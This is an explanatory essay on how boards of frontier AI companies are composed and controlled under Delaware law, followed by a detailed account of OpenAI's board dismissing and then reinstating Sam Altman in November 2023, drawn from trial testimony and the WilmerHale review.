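# Board composition, conflicts of interest and communication in frontier AI companies

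## What a company board does and how AI companies differ

A board of directors has legal authority over a company, including the power to hire and dismiss its chief executive. Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, and their boards have authority over decisions with consequences well outside the firm, such as whether to release a new model. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet; Meta; and SpaceX, the rocket company that has owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI since February 2026.

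Much of the debate about these boards concerns who sits on them. Directors often have ties to the executives they oversee, to investors or to rival companies. Such a tie can be a conflict of interest, meaning a personal interest or a duty to someone else that could bias a decision. The other major concern is that directors get most of their information about a company from the people they oversee.

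### Owners, directors and officers

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors. The directors decide the company's direction, and the officers (the chief executive and other senior executives) run it day to day and answer to the directors. These roles are legally distinct even when one person fills all three, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, where he is a large shareholder, chairman of the board and chief executive.

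A board's exact legal role depends on where the company incorporates, which for large American companies is very often Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board can either manage the business or direct the people who do. Boards of large companies do the latter. *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, a legal text, describes officers as carrying out policies that the board has "supposedly" fixed. The word "supposedly" seems fair, because full-time executives write most of the plans that part-time directors approve.

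Shareholders can choose a company's directors, but even owning most of the shares does not entitle them to run the company directly. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) summarises a case in which a court struck down a majority shareholder's attempt to bypass the board and install officers. Shareholders traditionally elect directors by plurality vote, in which the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate needs only one vote. A growing number of companies require a majority instead.

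In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove directors, normally at any time and without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, so that only some seats come up for election each year, shareholders need a cause unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. If one class of shares elects a particular director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Directors cannot remove one another, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains, citing the 2010 ruling *Kurtz v. Holbrook*. A board can therefore fire a chief executive but cannot, by itself, remove that person from the board. Nonprofits have no shareholders, and Delaware gives them more freedom to write their own rules. Many let the sitting directors choose and remove directors.

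Under the Delaware Code's default rules, a board acts by majority vote of the directors present at a meeting, and more than half of all directors must attend for the meeting to be valid. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a valid meeting, and three of those five can bind the company. Acting without a meeting is harder, because every director must consent in writing. A board therefore cannot use written consent to dismiss a chief executive who is also a director unless the chief executive signs it.

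A board's strongest power is dismissing the chief executive, because it is the one order that does not need the chief executive's cooperation. In principle, directors could overrule any single decision by vote, but the executives then have to carry out the new decision, and directors who meet only occasionally cannot easily check whether they have. The possibility of dismissal also gives the chief executive a reason to take the board's milder requests seriously. However, dismissal is of little use to directors who object to one product launch but think the company is otherwise well run.

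Young technology companies usually raise money from venture capital funds. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that these funds typically insist on board seats in return, partly to influence the hiring and firing of senior managers. OpenAI, however, began as a nonprofit. When it later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, it gave the subsidiary's investors no right to seats on the nonprofit's board.

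### What directors owe, and to whom

A director is a fiduciary, which the textbook publisher Lumen Learning defines as a person who holds power for someone else's benefit. That position carries legal obligations called fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and give serious decisions the attention they deserve. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own, and to avoid or deal with any conflict of interest. For example, a director who approves a bad acquisition after an afternoon's thought may breach the duty of care, while one who approves it because a relative owns the target may breach the duty of loyalty, even after long deliberation.

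Nonprofit directors also have a duty to act in the interest of the organisation's mission, which an explainer by a management scholar at Digital Planet, a Tufts University site, calls the duty of obedience. Directors of an ordinary company who pass up a large profit for the good of the world have to justify that to shareholders, while nonprofit directors may have to justify taking the profit. According to the same explainer, nonprofit directors are typically unpaid and, unless they work for the organisation, have no financial stake in it. This removes one source of bias, but it also means they have less to lose personally if the organisation fails.

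### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* does not rank the interests that directors must balance. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, states that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

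Under the Delaware Code, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public purpose or is affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together. For companies listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

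The difference between those thresholds is large at the scale of AI companies. For a listed company worth more than $100 million, the $2 million threshold is the lower one, so a fairly modest investor could bring a case against Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would together need $10 billion of shares. Investors with that much money in a company may be less likely than others to object that it puts too much weight on profit.

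A shareholder who clears the threshold then faces a legal test that is generous to directors. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's business court, first applied the test in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the facts. A private company needed money and turned to two existing investors, one of which had two representatives on the company's board. The board formed a special committee of directors without a conflict to negotiate. Under the resulting deal, the investors received debt that they could convert into shares. Converting it would raise their stake from about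 25% to nearly 85%.

Other shareholders sued the committee, arguing among other things that it had not properly checked whether a better deal was available. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that this cannot be the sole aim in a public benefit corporation, where directors must balance all the interests, and it dismissed the claims. The plaintiffs had objected to the financial result for shareholders and had not challenged how the committee balanced the interests as a whole.

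This is only one case about one financing, but it fits the text of the statute. The public purpose gives directors a defence when they put something ahead of profit, but does much less to force them to do so. A board that wanted to favour profit could probably rely on the same test. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly says that the company's legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them answerable to the public. If that is right, how much weight the public interest gets depends a good deal on who picks the directors.

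### Who picks the directors

Control differs a lot between the five companies. Founder control is the most common arrangement, and it usually rests on dual-class shares, where the founder's shares carry more votes than the ones the public can buy. Meta's founder shares carry ten votes each. According to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, Zuckerberg had more than 61% of the votes and 14% of the economic interest. In 2026 a proposal on this structure failed with 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted against it, at least two thirds of the other votes were in favour.

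Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half of the votes. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which shareholders receive before the annual vote, lists both among the ten candidates for the board. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a candidate to win a majority of the votes present, so nobody can win a seat if both founders object. Neither founder is chief executive, so Sundar Pichai, who is, answers to people who can outvote him, unlike Zuckerberg.

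SpaceX gives one person the most control. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders separately elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, so they would elect six members of a ten-person board. Musk owns the great majority of these shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his overall voting power after the stock market listing at about 82%.

| Company | Who elects most of the directors (late 2026) | Who elects the rest |
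|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all of them | – |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust: four of seven | Shareholders; the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Shareholders; Page and Brin have just over half of the votes | Same vote |
| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes | Same vote |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Class B shareholders, in effect Musk | All voting shareholders; Musk has about 82% of the votes |

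OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual because a body with a public mission chooses most or all of their directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company while owning only 26% of it. Anthropic combines this kind of arrangement with founder voting rights, which *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares with those at the founder-controlled companies. However, the founders cannot vote on the four seats that the trust fills.

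A board can still formally dismiss a founder who controls the company, but this power is hard to use because the founder can respond by replacing the directors. In *Klaassen v. Allegro*, a Delaware judge ruled on one such dispute (Laster, 2013). The board of a software company had dismissed its chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, who held a majority of the votes. Klaassen then claimed to have removed two directors and filled three seats by signing a written consent.

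SpaceX's charter prevents this kind of fight because nobody can remove Musk as director, chairman or chief executive without the approval of a majority of the Class B votes, which Musk controls, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* notes that boards of founder-led companies typically keep at least the formal authority to try to remove the founder. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from an association of pension funds and other large investors, accepted that founder-led companies can create substantial value. But it urged SpaceX to issue a single class of voting shares or, failing that, to let the extra votes expire within a limited period; the association generally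 favours seven years. The effect of founder control on safety depends heavily on the founder, because someone in Musk's position could hold back a profitable but dangerous model, or release it, without fearing the shareholders or the board.

A board with the legal power to overrule the chief executive still has to know when to use it. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers. This is sensible, since part-time directors could hardly function otherwise, but it lets executives supply much of the evidence on which the board judges them. The board also needs the company to survive its decision. An AI company depends on researchers who can find work elsewhere within days and on investors who pay for its computing power, and both groups may prefer the chief executive to the directors. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and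 took him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anyone designing such a board has to make it able to overrule the executives despite its dependence on them, the staff and the investors.

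## How OpenAI's board removed and lost its chief executive in 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Much of the detailed evidence about that week comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves. Lawyers questioned most of the main participants under oath, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard testimony in April and May 2026.

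The witnesses mostly agree about the order of events but disagree about whether Altman misled the board. Many of them had a stake in the answer. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from office, and the former directors were defending a decision that had lost them their seats.

### From nine directors to six

The board belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the for-profit subsidiary. The day after the dismissal, Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. The board had nine directors at the start of 2023.

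| Director | Background | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost his job and his seat on 17 November; regained the job |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chairman of the board | Lost his seat on 17 November |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted for the dismissal; left the board in the settlement |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Voted for the dismissal; left in the settlement |
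| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for the dismissal; left in the settlement |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Voted for the dismissal; kept his seat |
| Reid Hoffman | Founder of LinkedIn, venture capital investor | Left in January |
| Shivon Zilis | Former adviser to OpenAI | Left in March |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman | Left in July |

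Hoffman said he was leaving to avoid conflicts with his investments, but a reader commenting under Loeber's timeline, citing the news site Semafor, said that Altman forced him out. Loeber found no stated reason for Zilis's departure. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* places it after Musk launched xAI, a rival lab. Hurd left to run for president and dropped out of the race in October.

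The six remaining directors did not fill the empty seats. They argued for months over whom to appoint, according to a 2023 news report by Metz and colleagues, which the writer Gwern lists in an online bibliography on the affair.

These departures made Altman's removal possible. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had considered proposing the removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The day after the dismissal, Loeber guessed that it would have been less likely if even one of the three had still been on the board, and Sutskever's testimony supports this. The three apparently left for separate reasons, and nobody seems to have planned the change. After they left, four votes were enough to remove Altman.

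### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner published a research paper that discussed OpenAI. During Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI described it as an article criticising the company. Sutskever no longer remembered the criticism but remembered that Toner had praised Anthropic, a direct competitor. He found this strange for an OpenAI director to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate".

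Altman confronted a director over the paper, according to the same report by Metz and colleagues. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and testified that he had supported the idea at least at one point. According to WIRED, Brockman also supported removing her but did not give a reason. He had also wanted D'Angelo removed from the board, or at least excluded from some of its business, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT.

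If Toner knew her seat was in danger, she had a personal reason to want Altman gone. But directors who already thought Altman resisted oversight would probably have seen an attempt to remove her as further evidence of it. The paper cannot explain the whole vote, since Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman long before it came out.

Whether Toner should have published the paper is a separate question. A nonprofit director owes loyalty to the organisation's mission, so publicly criticising the organisation is not disloyal in itself. But a director can usually raise the criticism at board meetings first.

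### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever discussed Altman's future with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo while he was discussing Toner's future with Altman, or soon after. One of the three, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them. He responded with a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Sutskever answered "Termination" when a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate against Altman.

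Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to those three directors. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. These precautions are understandable for someone accusing his boss, but they also kept the accusations from anyone who might have corrected them.

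Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and some of the allegations were hearsay. For example, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with a colleague, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever also relied on Murati when he wrote that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and he did not check this with Brockman.

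Perhaps the most serious example concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo and the DSB, a body that reviewed the safety of new models. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of the review, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. Under questioning, he could not say whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against it, and he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

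The memo named several people who could have confirmed or denied parts of it. Sutskever had not spoken to Peter Welinder, whom he listed as a witness, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings between Murati and Altman. He had suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but did not know whether anyone had. When asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He had fully believed Murati. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

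The accusations may still be true. Sutskever said he had not learned any facts that changed his view, and at least one of his examples was first-hand. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati had put her complaints to Altman in writing in September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes from that document, in which she objected to "constant panic" over projects and people and asked Altman to bring concerns about her work to her directly.

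Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) covers Murati's own testimony, in which she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". This corroborates the memo somewhat, but less than a new witness would have, because it is mostly the same person's evidence again. Murati also called her concerns "completely management related", a milder charge than the one on the first page of Sutskever's memo.

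Sutskever said in a deposition that the process before the removal was "rushed", and blamed the board's inexperience. By then he had some reason to favour OpenAI, because he still held a financial interest in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But he also confirmed his accusations against Altman, which did not help the company.

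### From 17 to 22 November

Altman spent Thursday 16 November at an international conference in San Francisco. Field reports that on the same day Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended his employment and made Murati interim chief executive.

*Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) reports that Altman joined a video call at noon on Friday and found the board waiting. Sutskever told him he was being removed, according to Mollman (2023). Brockman was not on the call. Minutes later the four directors held another surprise meeting and removed Brockman from the board as well. OpenAI's directors, like those of many nonprofits, could remove one another.

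OpenAI announced the dismissal that day, and Fortune (2023) reported that Murati would take over in the interim. The announcement said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no examples, so employees, investors and reporters had to guess what he had concealed. Altman's side soon gave its own account. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard about calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees there had been "an evil coup".

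Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had no warning. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a director should have contacted him first. The board had told few people because an early word to Microsoft could have reached Altman. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, and when Nadella asked the directors for specifics after the news was out, he could not get clear answers.

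Over the weekend of 18 and 19 November, the board negotiated about Altman's possible return while also looking for alternatives. Investors, led by Microsoft, pushed for a new board, according to Mollman. At one meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is a defensible view of a nonprofit director's duty, because the mission was to benefit humanity and the company was a means to that end. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these were such circumstances. Toner's answer is unlikely to have helped the board win the executives' cooperation, which it badly needed.

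Sutskever testified that, on Saturday or Sunday, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, joined a call with the directors. The Amodeis were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact.

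Toner disputes this account. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes a post in which she denied bringing about the call and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* reports that, when asked at the trial about Dario Amodei as a possible chief executive of OpenAI, she called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The two statements are compatible, since a director can consider an option without supporting it. Sutskever, who hated the idea, could easily have mistaken a willingness to discuss it for support.

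The board needed alternatives partly because its first plan, to have Murati steady the company, had failed. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of another news report, says that she became unwilling to serve as interim chief executive while the whole executive team was threatening to resign. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision and did not see that she had a pivotal part in doing so herself. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati did not tell her team that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. Text messages indicate that she rehired Altman during the weekend and that D'Angelo knew.

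On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. In a new statement they defended the dismissal, saying Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The statement gave a clearer reason than Friday's but still no examples, and Murati apparently refused to sign it. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours that night. At about 2:30 in the morning Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Directionally very bad."

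By Monday 20 November Nadella had offered jobs at Microsoft to Altman, Brockman and every OpenAI employee. He testified that he wanted to keep the group together, and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or xAI. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, with Murati's name first. The offer made their threat credible because it gave them somewhere to go together. The directors could have kept their legal authority over OpenAI but lost almost all of its employees.

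Sutskever also signed. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, report that he "deeply regrets" his role and threatened to quit unless the board resigned. He had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal. At the trial he said that he had changed sides to try to save the company. In his deposition he denied having worried about losing his shares.

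The same evening, Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance. He left open whether Microsoft would seek board seats (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

The board decided on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Altman was back by Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chairman alongside Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

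Altman had set conditions for returning. Another report in The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes him as wanting a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he clarified that the outgoing board had formally rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider. That correctly describes who held the legal power, but Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, doubted that the board could really hire and fire OpenAI's executives. *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* describes how Molo presented messages that Altman, Nadella and Taylor had exchanged that weekend. Molo had a point, since Altman was able to demand that the directors who had dismissed him leave as a condition of his return.

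### The directors' case

Toner and McCauley both defended Altman's removal by citing his lack of candour. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report Toner's testimony that the directors had "no one single cause" but spoke among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. One starting point for the removal was Sutskever's approach to Toner. His and Murati's concerns added to the board's existing worries, including about things Altman had not told it. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" resulting from Altman's behaviour, and cited reports that others at OpenAI were "copying" his dishonesty.

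The case for dismissing Altman is stronger than a list of incidents might suggest, because it doesn't require any single falsehood to be grave enough to justify dismissal. McCauley had thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but that depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. Executives supply most of a board's information, so once directors have, in McCauley's words, "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", they have to doubt much of their other information too. This distrust also helps to explain why the board acted in secret. Directors who thought that Altman manipulated the board's processes had little reason to give him several weeks' notice, especially when he had recently been discussing the removal of one of them.

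David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, supported part of this case as an expert witness. He testified that a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. However, Musk's lawyers had hired him at $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume certain facts, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Sutskever, whose memo discussed that model, had been unable to say whether the review took place.

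The directors were much less persuasive in public. In December 2023 Toner said the reason for the dismissal was a lack of trust, not AI safety. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) also reports her allegation that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her. She gave a further account the following May, six months after the staff had taken sides (Fortune, 2024). If the directors had given a few documented examples on 17 November, employees might have reacted differently, though many of the best examples came from Murati, who was not prepared to defend them in front of her team.

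### Altman's account

Altman denies lying to the board. He told the jury in May 2026 that his dismissal resulted from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He criticised how the directors handled his removal, and said that he was angry and hurt and at first did not want to return.

There are good arguments in Altman's defense. The directors acted on the accusations without giving him a chance to answer them, and many of the accusations concerned what he had told one colleague about another. In a fast-growing company, two people can leave separate conversations with different impressions without anyone having lied to them. Some of Sutskever's examples also look more like evasiveness than dishonesty. In one, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman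 fired, and Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. A chief executive who avoids saying no may well end up telling people incompatible things, which is a serious fault in a manager but different from deceit.

But Molo named four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. Their accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and Toner and McCauley relied partly on both. But Toner and McCauley had also dealt with Altman directly for years, and Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Murati said Altman had not always told her the truth.

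The staff's support for Altman is weaker evidence of his honesty than the number of signatures suggests. Employees knew whether they wanted to work for him and had good grounds to object to how the board removed him. But they had little basis for judging what he had told the board, and Sutskever had sent his evidence to only three people.

Altman has since criticised the arrangement that brought him back. In a podcast that came up at the trial, he said that the board had the legal ability to dismiss him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called its own kind of governance failure.

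### The WilmerHale review and the reforms

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board that included Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his dismissal. It concluded that the board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

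Both sides can cite WilmerHale's findings, but a few are narrower than they may look. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November accurately gave the board's decision and its reasons. The directors were therefore honest about why they acted, but they could still have been wrong about Altman. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. Very little that a chief executive does would mandate it, and a board with broad discretion can dismiss someone for much less, so this finding is little evidence of whether the dismissal was wise.

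WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. Toner's December 2023 interview supports this finding. But safety probably affected how much distrust the directors were willing to tolerate. McCauley testified to growing doubts about the nonprofit's oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Murati told Altman in a message that weekend that the directors did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the highly capable AI that OpenAI was trying to build).

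The review rests on far more evidence than Sutskever's memo did, but OpenAI's summary gives only its conclusions, not the evidence behind them. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board as part of the settlement that restored Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. The committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed full confidence in both.

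OpenAI announced several reforms together with the findings:

- new corporate governance guidelines
- a stronger conflict-of-interest policy
- an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors
- additional board committees, including one for mission and strategy
- three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart

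Altman rejoined the board at the same time. Of the reforms, the hotline most directly addresses the events of 2023, because it gives an executive in Sutskever's position a way to report concerns other than by disappearing email. All three new directors already sat on the boards of other companies, which partly addresses Sutskever's complaint that the old board was inexperienced in board matters. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors who had left.

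### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

OpenAI won the case on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, a ground unrelated to Altman's candour. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors reached this finding after deliberating for two hours. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims.

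A court that finds a claim was filed after the statute of limitations expired does not need to decide whether the accusations are true, so neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Altman had misled the board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) nevertheless judged that he had "hardly emerged unscathed" from the testimony. A verdict on the substance might not have settled the question either, because Musk was suing for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and those claims did not require the court to decide whether four directors had been right to dismiss him.

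## Why disputes on small boards can break out suddenly

Altman's dismissal surprised almost everyone outside the boardroom, although Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year. One explanation for this kind of suddenness has four premises:

1. On a small board, one or two departures can create a new majority.
2. Directors who expect to lose a vote stay silent until they expect to win it.
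3. Directors who prepare in secret leave facts unchecked, and leave staff and investors unprepared.
4. If dismissal is the only strong power that a board uses, a serious disagreement will first become visible as a dismissal.

If all four premises hold, a board can look calm for months and then remove a chief executive within days, without having checked its case properly or planned for the aftermath. The dismissal might still be justified, since the argument only concerns how it happens. Only the first premise is about board size. The other three could hold on a board of twenty, so adding directors would not necessarily solve the problem.

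### Counting the votes

Suppose the four directors who eventually removed Altman had already wanted to remove him when OpenAI's board still had nine members, and the other five would have voted against them.

| Directors | Latest departure | Votes needed | Result with four votes for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | – | 5 | Fails, 4 to 5 |
| 8 | Hoffman, January | 5 | Fails in a tie, 4 to 4 |
| 7 | Zilis, March | 4 | Passes, 4 to 3 |
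| 6 | Hurd, July | 4 | Passes, 4 to 2 |

On these assumptions, Zilis's departure reduced the number of votes needed to four. Hurd's did not reduce it further, but it left one fewer person to persuade or keep uninformed. Under Delaware's default rules, four directors are too few for a valid meeting of a board of nine but enough for a board of six or seven, so the four also no longer needed a fifth director present. This assumes that the organisation's bylaws do not count empty seats towards the total.

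The assumptions are probably too strong. Sutskever's testimony does not establish that Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo already wanted Altman gone in January, and on a board of nine, persuading one opponent shifts the vote as much as two opponents leaving. But Sutskever did think about the problem roughly this way. He thought removal was not feasible until the majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he attributes that change to a series of rapid departures, though he could no longer remember who had left or why.

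Larger boards are less sensitive to departures, but the advantage is small when the two sides are close in size. Four dissenters on a board of nine gain a majority if two of their opponents leave. Eight dissenters on a board of eighteen, the same proportion, need three departures. The gap is wider for smaller factions. Three dissenters out of nine need four departures, while six out of eighteen need seven. A large board therefore protects a chief executive fairly well against a small group of critics, but much less well once nearly half of the directors oppose the chief executive.

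### From silence to dismissal

A director who criticises the chief executive and loses the vote has to keep working with a chief executive who may want a more agreeable board. This was a real risk at OpenAI, where Toner's seat was under discussion in the weeks before Altman's dismissal. Each director therefore has good reason to wait before speaking up, but when several wait, nobody knows how many share their doubts. Sutskever testified that he had not interacted often with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he raised Altman's management with Toner. On a board like that, a few private conversations can reveal a majority that none of its members knew about.

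Outvoted directors can still have their dissent recorded in the minutes or ask for an outside review, and some people will complain even when they expect to lose. Murati, who was not a director, put her objections to Altman in writing.

The evidence for the third premise is strong at OpenAI, where Sutskever's memo relied heavily on second-hand claims he had not checked. The directors were just as unprepared for the reaction. LegalTech News describes a planned sale of employees' shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk, so many employees had money at stake as well as loyalty to him. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, judged during the crisis that the board appeared oblivious to what motivated its employees and investors.

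The company's explanations over that weekend made things worse. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) quotes a message to staff in which the company blamed a "breakdown in communications" and ruled out malfeasance and problems with financial, safety or security practices. Employees still had no example of what Altman had done.

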